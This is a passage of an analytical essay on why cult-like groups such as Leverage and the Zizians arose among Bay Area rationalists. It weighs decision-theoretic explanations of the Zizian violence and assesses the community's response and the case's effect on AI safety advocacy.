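The community's ideas are also part of the explanation. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on the implications of a belief, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual means. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. But an error in a theory does more damage when people live by it. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities", and their distrust of conventional experts can leave them deferring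 to a charismatic amateur.

Almost any sacrifice can seem worthwhile to people who believe human extinction is near, and those who cannot get a job in AI safety may join any project that promises to help. Dill reportedly made a similar argument on a smaller scale, telling his followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so they should spend whatever it took to cure him.

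Isolation then cuts members off from people who might object. Leverage's staff lived, worked and dated together, and their reputation made parties elsewhere awkward, so they went to fewer.

Brennan's most useful finding comes from asking people what they did all day. Members of troubled groups described tense, ten-hour conversations about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip. Former residents of Benton House talked about learning to drive and getting a first programming job. The same contrast appeared within Leverage, between the psychology teams and the cryptocurrency project. This is the closest the essay comes to a controlled comparison, because the groups shared much of their culture but did different things. But it doesn't show whether the activities caused the trouble, since a group already in conflict will spend more time talking about its conflicts.

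Read, writing from outside the community, offered the simpler explanation that the rationalist programme "effectively generates potential cult subjects". In Read's account, it attracts people who feel inadequate and want to improve themselves, then teaches them to follow an argument wherever it leads, so they lose the ordinary ability to dismiss an idea because it "sounds nuts". Read sees Scientology and the self-improvement movements of 1960s and 1970s California as the community's ancestors. Read and Brennan both think openness to strange arguments is dangerous, but Read worked mainly from online documents and does not explain why the great majority of rationalists never join such a group. Brennan's comparison of daily activities at least suggests an answer.

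Based on this diagnosis, Brennan advises individuals to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and choose projects with some external measure of success. Brennan also advises them to distrust long chains of reasoning, especially any that end in hurting people. The community, in turn, is asked to be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and to stay in touch with friends in troubled groups without making them defend the group. Brennan also recommends "ethical injunctions", rules such as a ban on murder that people keep even when they have a seemingly good argument for breaking them.

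### Did decision theory cause the Zizian violence?

Many scholars treat a cult's beliefs as secondary to its methods of control. Brennan disagrees about the Zizians and writes that they turned to violence because they believed in an obscure decision theory under which they should "always escalate when threatened". The belief starts from a respectable argument about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can predict how each victim will respond and threatens only those who will pay. Even if paying looks better once the threat has arrived, a victim who follows timeless decision theory chooses as if the choice also determined the blackmailer's prediction. Someone who reliably refuses will then receive few threats, because the blackmailer gains nothing from threatening them.

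This argument works only if the blackmailer can foresee the refusal and makes threats because they are likely to succeed. It also supports refusing, not attacking. The Zizians reportedly went further. The anonymous warning website, which Read quotes, attributes to them the view that surrender is never valid, because bitter resistance makes coercion not worth attempting. Read could not find this stated in LaSota's own writing.

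An illustrative calculation shows how much the stronger rule must deter threats to be worthwhile. Suppose a person loses 10 points by yielding to a threat and 1,000 by fighting one. Yielding to 200 threats loses as much as fighting two, so always fighting is better only if it makes threats more than 100 times rarer. If 98 per cent of the 200 threats would come from people who know about the policy and stay away, the person still has four fights and loses 4,000 points. A quiet refusal that lost 50 points would need to make threats only a little more than five times rarer.

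The theory is a poor fit for the situations in which the violence occurred. A landlord who is owed rent wants his tenants out no matter how he expects them to react, and a border agent who stops a car is unlikely to know the occupants' views on blackmail. Neither resembles a blackmailer who chooses victims by predicting who will pay. But people can act on a bad argument, so the poor fit does not prove that nobody followed the theory.

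Brennan's evidence that they did is suggestive. LaSota's associates had argued for their version of decision theory for years before the first attack. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so if he killed Lind as prosecutors allege, isolation and direct pressure from her would explain less. But Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of its inner workings is speculative, which is hard to reconcile with the certainty of the conclusion. Lind's killing also has a more ordinary alleged motive, to prevent him from testifying.

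During her own crisis, Taylor feared that a MIRI executive would have her killed, and she thought through how people following different decision theories would respond to a gun. She knew decision theory far better than most people and was severely paranoid, yet she hurt nobody. So the theory cannot be sufficient to cause violence, though it may have helped some of the accused justify it. Their trials may produce better evidence of what they were thinking.

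### Is half a dozen a lot?

Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, but says that some of them did no harm beyond "bad takes". The essay names Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians as three that did more harm. Whether three is a lot depends on how many groups they are compared with, and nobody has established that number. In the 2021 discussion of Curzi's essay, a commenter guessed that there were about 50 small rationalist and effective altruist groups. Three out of 50 would be worrying, but the share would be much smaller if the count included all the shared houses, start-ups, camps and meetups the community has produced since 2009.

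It is also unclear which groups the rationalists should be compared with. The Bay Area and the coast to its south have long attracted people who want to remake their minds, through places like the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre, and the personal-growth seminars that Read mentions. Taylor thinks San Francisco's start-up culture regularly produces cult-like organisations. Leverage's strangest practices came partly from this wider scene. If other ambitious, young and poorly housed groups in the region go wrong as often as rationalist ones, the Sequences may matter much less than the location.

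Yudkowsky argued in *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult* (2007) that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness through ordinary loyalty and conformity unless its members keep working to prevent it. His *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, from the same year, describes how moderates tend to leave first when a group's beliefs suffer a setback, so those who remain become more extreme. Knowing about the danger did not protect Leverage, whose staff repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to avoid becoming one.

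Media coverage also distorts the count of cases. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". An abusive workplace where people talk about demons is more likely to be written about than an ordinary abusive workplace.

Research on new religious movements suggests that former members' accounts need careful reading. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that people who leave a group on bad terms tend to judge it more harshly, especially if those around them disapprove of it. It adds that coercive control is relatively rare compared with stories of mind control. Many of Leverage's former staff had friends in communities that already looked down on it. Curzi's and Dama's explanations for their suffering are therefore less certain than the suffering itself. The research gives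 no base rate to compare the rationalists with.

Even the three harmful groups differed in important ways. Leverage had salaries, funders and a founder who eventually closed it, and its reported harms were mainly psychological. Black Lotus relied heavily on one man. LaSota's associates had no formal organisation, and five of them face homicide charges. All three groups were isolated and highly ambitious, so Brennan's warnings are sensible whatever the base rate turns out to be. But nothing in the history of Leverage or Black Lotus would have led an observer to expect killings.

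## How did rationalists respond, and was AI safety advocacy harmed?

Many rationalists already knew some of the people in the news. Soon after the January 2025 killings, Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's operators, started a discussion there called *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond* (Pace, 2025). One commenter remembered Bauckholt as a "nonviolent nerd" and wanted to know how she had ended up in a gunfight. Another, who had been worried about Snyder for some time before his arrest, wrote that "a ball was dropped".

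People were also frightened. Pace told readers to make sure they were safe before helping anyone else, and suggested they post under pseudonyms and have a language model rephrase their comments to disguise their writing style. One commenter alleged that LaSota had long been threatening to murder rationalists. Another was mainly afraid that more rationalists would be drawn in, as Bauckholt had been.

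### Disowning the group

Some rationalists answered that the community had already shut LaSota out and that her circle saw rationalist institutions as enemies. One commenter in Pace's thread said that CFAR had refunded her ticket to the 2019 reunion, where she then protested, and that several community leaders had informally agreed not to invite her to events.

This defence is stronger for the period after 2019 than for the years before. When LessWrong users discussed the New York Times profile of July 2025, one who lived far from California asked whether LaSota had really been a typical rationalist at the start, as the profile implied. Someone who had known her replied that she was clearly an outlier, but that her dark robes were not much stranger than what other people wore to Bay Area parties. Another pointed out that she had gone on long walks with Salamon and had well-connected friends.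 The community excluded her only after she had been an eccentric member for several years.

It is also unclear whom the community was disowning. One commenter distinguished two senses of "Zizian", readers who sympathised with LaSota's blog and members of an alleged criminal conspiracy. A self-described Zizian in the first sense had doubted that any coordinated group existed. After the arrests, they conceded that it would be "kinda dumb" to deny any connection between the events, though they did not know how organised the people involved were.

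Others disowned LaSota's reasoning. One commenter disputed the claim that she had "done the math" on decision theory, arguing that nobody could have, because the theories are only partly formalised and the formal parts require enormous amounts of computation. A self-described radical vegan objected on more practical grounds that if LaSota's associates wanted to escalate every conflict over a grave wrong, they had no reason under the theory to fight a landlord or a police officer while leaving the heads of animal farming companies alone. This is a good argument that the violence did not apply the theory consistently.

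### Accepting part of the blame

Anna Salamon of CFAR has gone further than most of the community's leaders in accepting some responsibility. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) reports that she admitted rationalist meetups were unintentionally a perfect breeding ground for a group like the Zizians. The wording is SFist's, and the article does not say when or to whom she admitted this.

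In July 2025, Salamon spoke to The New York Times more about the people around LaSota. She thought they had arrived "hoping to become one of the main characters in the story", discovered that they would not be, and decided to make themselves main characters anyway. She had earlier told NBC News that many young people would have had "OK lives" if they had not met LaSota's network. These remarks put most of the responsibility on LaSota's circle, but newcomers could hope for a leading part only because the community was telling a story about saving the world. Brennan gives a similar explanation of why such groups form.

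Yudkowsky mostly declined to comment on the Zizians, but he said in a statement to the same newspaper that many early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of those who made a home in the community turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". His account suggests that the community should have been more careful about whom it let in, and Salamon's admission suggests that it should also have changed what happened at its events.

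Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had offered a more structural explanation in 2023, before the January 2025 killings. In *My Tentative Best Guess on How EAs and Rationalists*, he argued that an unconventional community invents new standards and social structures, which go badly wrong more often because they have not been "selected for not-exploding" as older ones have. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought it unusual for so small a community to produce several cult-like groups, and suspected that its ways of thinking or its social life were the cause. Another replied that the community was no longer small by Bay Area standards and that the region had been producing cults since at least the 1960s, though neither commenter gave any numbers.

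### Snyder's letter to Yudkowsky

SFist's *Suspect in Vallejo Murder Distances Himself From Zizian Cult* (2025) quotes at length from the letter Snyder dictated from jail to a San Francisco Chronicle journalist. Snyder said that he was not one of LaSota's friends and that neither she nor they endorsed him. He called himself one of Yudkowsky's "students", though he said they had never met. According to Snyder, they had once exchanged messages about a mathematical proof of his, which later won a prize for AI alignment research.

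In most of the letter, Snyder pleaded with Yudkowsky to accept that animals are people. He called this "critical to saving the world" and wrote that if Yudkowsky had understood it, he would have become pessimistic about humanity much sooner and could have avoided starting an AI arms race. Snyder refused to answer the journalist's questions about his motives or about whether anyone had told him to kill Lind.

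Yudkowsky refused to read the letter, telling the Chronicle that "audience should not be a reward for crime." He said that many people ask him to read their work and he is usually too busy and tired, so reading a criminal's first would be "a slap in their faces." Snyder had not been convicted of anything, but the principle does not depend on his guilt. If killing someone could get a famous thinker's attention, other people might try it too.

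Snyder's letter weakens the claim that the violence was the work of a group the community had expelled, because he disavowed LaSota and claimed Yudkowsky as an influence. But the letter is poor evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas led to Lind's death. Snyder mainly tried to persuade Yudkowsky to adopt a moral view, and he did not explain the killing.

### Was there a lesson?

One commenter in Pace's thread asked whether the community had made an avoidable mistake or had been unlucky in who came to its workshops. They suggested that rationalists should have firmly opposed drug use, taken the dangers of self-experimentation more seriously and removed LaSota sooner.

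Another participant objected that a stricter attitude to psychedelic drugs would not have helped, because LaSota reportedly avoided them. A ban on "self-experimentation" would need to say what it forbids, since the term covers almost anything a person tries because it seems like a good idea. Removing her sooner would also have been difficult, the participant argued, because unusual clothes, names and psychological theories were common in the community, and it was unclear who had the authority to ban anyone from private houses. Someone else replied that LaSota had shown warning signs, and that they would now exclude anyone who did. The participant who identified with LaSota's ideas thought an earlier expulsion would only have started the conflict sooner.

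Other suggestions aimed to prevent another case. One was that CFAR spend at least the first day of a workshop on ideas that keep people steady, such as ethical injunctions, and perhaps send home anyone who had not understood them. Another was to estimate how many people as dangerous as LaSota there are per thousand active members in many communities, and then study the communities with the fewest. Nobody in the thread offered to do this, though it would supply the base rate missing from the argument over whether rationalists are unusually prone to such groups.

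Some people wanted to check on friends who might be drifting towards the group. One proposed looking for people who endorsed violence, demanded ideological purity from their friends or had recently become reclusive. There was some reason to think this could work, since people the proposer had spoken to had already considered all three of the newest suspects to be at risk. But such vigilance can easily fall on the wrong people. In the same thread, a commenter named an acquaintance who had once defended LaSota in a local chat group, and the acquaintance replied that anyone with questions could simply have asked her.

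CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong's operators appear not to have announced any rule changes because of the killings. CFAR's clearest reform, disbanding the committee that had handled complaints about Brent Dill, came earlier and over a different case. The changes people described were personal. One LessWrong user recalled pressing for LaSota and Danielson to attend a workshop. The user wrote that they had since accepted that they could not detect some kinds of pathology and now deferred to others.

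### Objections to the coverage

Much of the advice in the thread was about dealing with reporters. Several people recommended not talking to them at all, because journalists had an incentive to make the community sound bizarre. One warned that "off the record" is not legally binding, and asked whether somebody with media experience could become the community's single point of contact. But another LessWrong user observed that most articles on the group's ideas relied almost entirely on interviews with rationalists, so refusing to speak would have left reporters with sources who knew less.

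Commenters also offered alternatives to the "trans cult" explanation. One said that LaSota had originally recruited from online chat servers for queer rationalists, so the group's make-up reflected where she had looked. Others cited the community's own surveys. By one reader's count, 10.5 per cent of respondents to the 2016 survey were transgender or non-binary, as were 21 per cent of those who felt part of the community all the time. These figures make a mostly transgender splinter group less surprising.

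The longest argument with a reporter was over whether a hunger for religion explained the movement. Zack M. Davis, a rationalist writer who had questioned Cade Metz about his feature on Lighthaven, sent him a follow-up letter on 20 August 2025. He copied Jessica Taylor and Michael Vassar, who had helped found the community. Davis argued that if religious hunger were the explanation, the futurist Ray Kurzweil should have inspired a larger movement, since his promises of immortality and superintelligence sound much more like salvation. Davis thought Yudkowsky had succeeded because people fluent in science found his philosophy credible and put AI risk in the same category as global warming or an asteroid strike. Metz replied that Davis had explained his position well but that other positions deserved space too.

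In October Davis and Vassar met Metz in person. Vassar criticized the community, saying that it had stopped thinking once it became respectable and that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen faster than his record of correct predictions. A public quarrel like this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the community suppresses dissent, though Vassar is too independent to be good evidence of how ordinary members behave.

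One reader of *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* complained more bluntly that Metz's method could make any group of people with similar beliefs look like a cult. That is a fair objection to arguments based on ritual and shared vocabulary, but it does not address the evidence about Leverage's psychology teams, which concerned control over members' work, housing and therapy.

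### What rationalists feared

Some rationalists expected the case to damage their reputation and the causes they worked for. A newcomer to Pace's thread said they had first heard of effective altruism through Sam Bankman-Fried and were now reading about "a modern day Manson family". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter predicted that effective altruism would keep suffering from such incidents as long as it was associated with rationalism.

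Another forum user, writing about Robert Evans's podcast series, advised organisers to drop activities such as "circling", in which people sit together and describe what they feel about one another. These exercises quickly make strangers feel close, can stir up problems better handled by a therapist, and look like cult behaviour to outsiders. The user also thought effective altruists had done too little to explain themselves to the press.

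### Who has used the case

The most visible political use of the killings was against transgender people, and Ngo's book is the clearest example. In The Nation in March 2025, Byron argued that the coverage fed prejudice while President Trump was signing orders to limit trans people's rights.

Duncan used the Zizian violence against AI safety advocacy more directly, in the essay published on 16 September 2026. Eight days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Duncan argued that the public must understand the subculture that the loudest voices come from in order to judge the warning, and listed the "splinter sect" and its six deaths among that subculture's oddities. A speaker's background is relevant when listeners have to take a claim on trust, but Coxon's claim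 was about what AI developers believe, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within hours. Hubinger put his own odds of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. LaSota's history is irrelevant to whether the two men described their colleagues' views accurately.

A month later, Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, wrote of the community's members that "these people shouldn't make policy". Gyges's opening argument concerned Yudkowsky's influence and his willingness to risk nuclear war to stop dangerous AI research, not the killings. Gyges also quoted a September post by roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who said that people like Yudkowsky and Soares were so deep in "their sex cult and their high horse" that they had made themselves hard to take seriously. Roon then called Yudkowsky "one of the most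 powerful philosophers of this century" and a good man. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, dismissed Coxon's warning as a psy-op, according to Duncan. Neither roon's post nor Musk's remark mentioned the Zizians or depended on the killings.

### Is there any measurable harm?

No one appears to have traced a poll result, a change in funding or a failed bill to the killings. Rationalists who feared for their reputation were predicting harm. To test those predictions, a pollster would need to have asked the same questions about AI risk before and after January 2025, and to know which respondents had heard of the case. Effects on private decisions would be even harder to detect, because a legislator who declines a meeting leaves no record of the reason.

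Meanwhile, warnings about AI reached more powerful audiences. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that its conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier. It also said that members of Congress had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published that September, for its effect on their thinking. MIRI was asking for money, which gave it a reason to sound successful, but it admitted that it did not know how much of this would lead to action. Evidence from 2026 does not rely on MIRI's account. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which he asked AI experts, including Yudkowsky, whether humanity was in danger. After Coxon's resignation in September, more than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done.

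These events show that the killings did not shut the movement out of Congress and the laboratories, but the case may still have done harm. Suppose that 40 members of Congress would have spoken up after Coxon's letter without the killings, and only 25 did. The movement would have lost 15 supporters because of the case, but an observer would see only the 25 it gained. Rapid progress in AI, the book and the warnings from inside the laboratories all raised concern in the same period, and any of them could have hidden such a loss.

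The movement also had an image problem before the killings. Gyges describes an effort "over many years" to separate discussion of AI safety from Yudkowsky, in which people central to the community call themselves merely "rationalist adjacent". Any distance that advocates keep from the movement today may therefore have little to do with the Zizians.

### Should the movement rely less on rationalists?

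Those who want more distance between AI safety advocacy and the rationalist community can cite MIRI's own finding that people were more receptive when they heard about the danger through channels they already trusted. For most of the public, a Berkeley institute is not such a channel. Coxon's letter drew more than a hundred million views within a day, and his authority came from three years of building large models at OpenAI and Anthropic. If advocacy relied on many people like him, the next scandal in a rationalist group house would harm it less.

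The case for keeping rationalists as prominent spokespeople for AI safety is that much of the argument for it came from them. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and even roon takes what Yudkowsky says seriously. Davis believed that rationalist philosophy was what first persuaded technologists, so spokespeople who left it out might be more respectable but less convincing. Distancing AI safety from rationalists can also look like concealment, and Gyges treats every attempt to play down Yudkowsky's influence as further proof of something to hide.

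Advocates could address most of both concerns by recruiting more messengers from outside the community while being open about where the ideas came from. That would not satisfy Gyges, who regards everyone else in AI safety as a smokescreen for the Berkeley core. But legislators could then consult people whose credibility does not depend on how the rationalist community treats its members.
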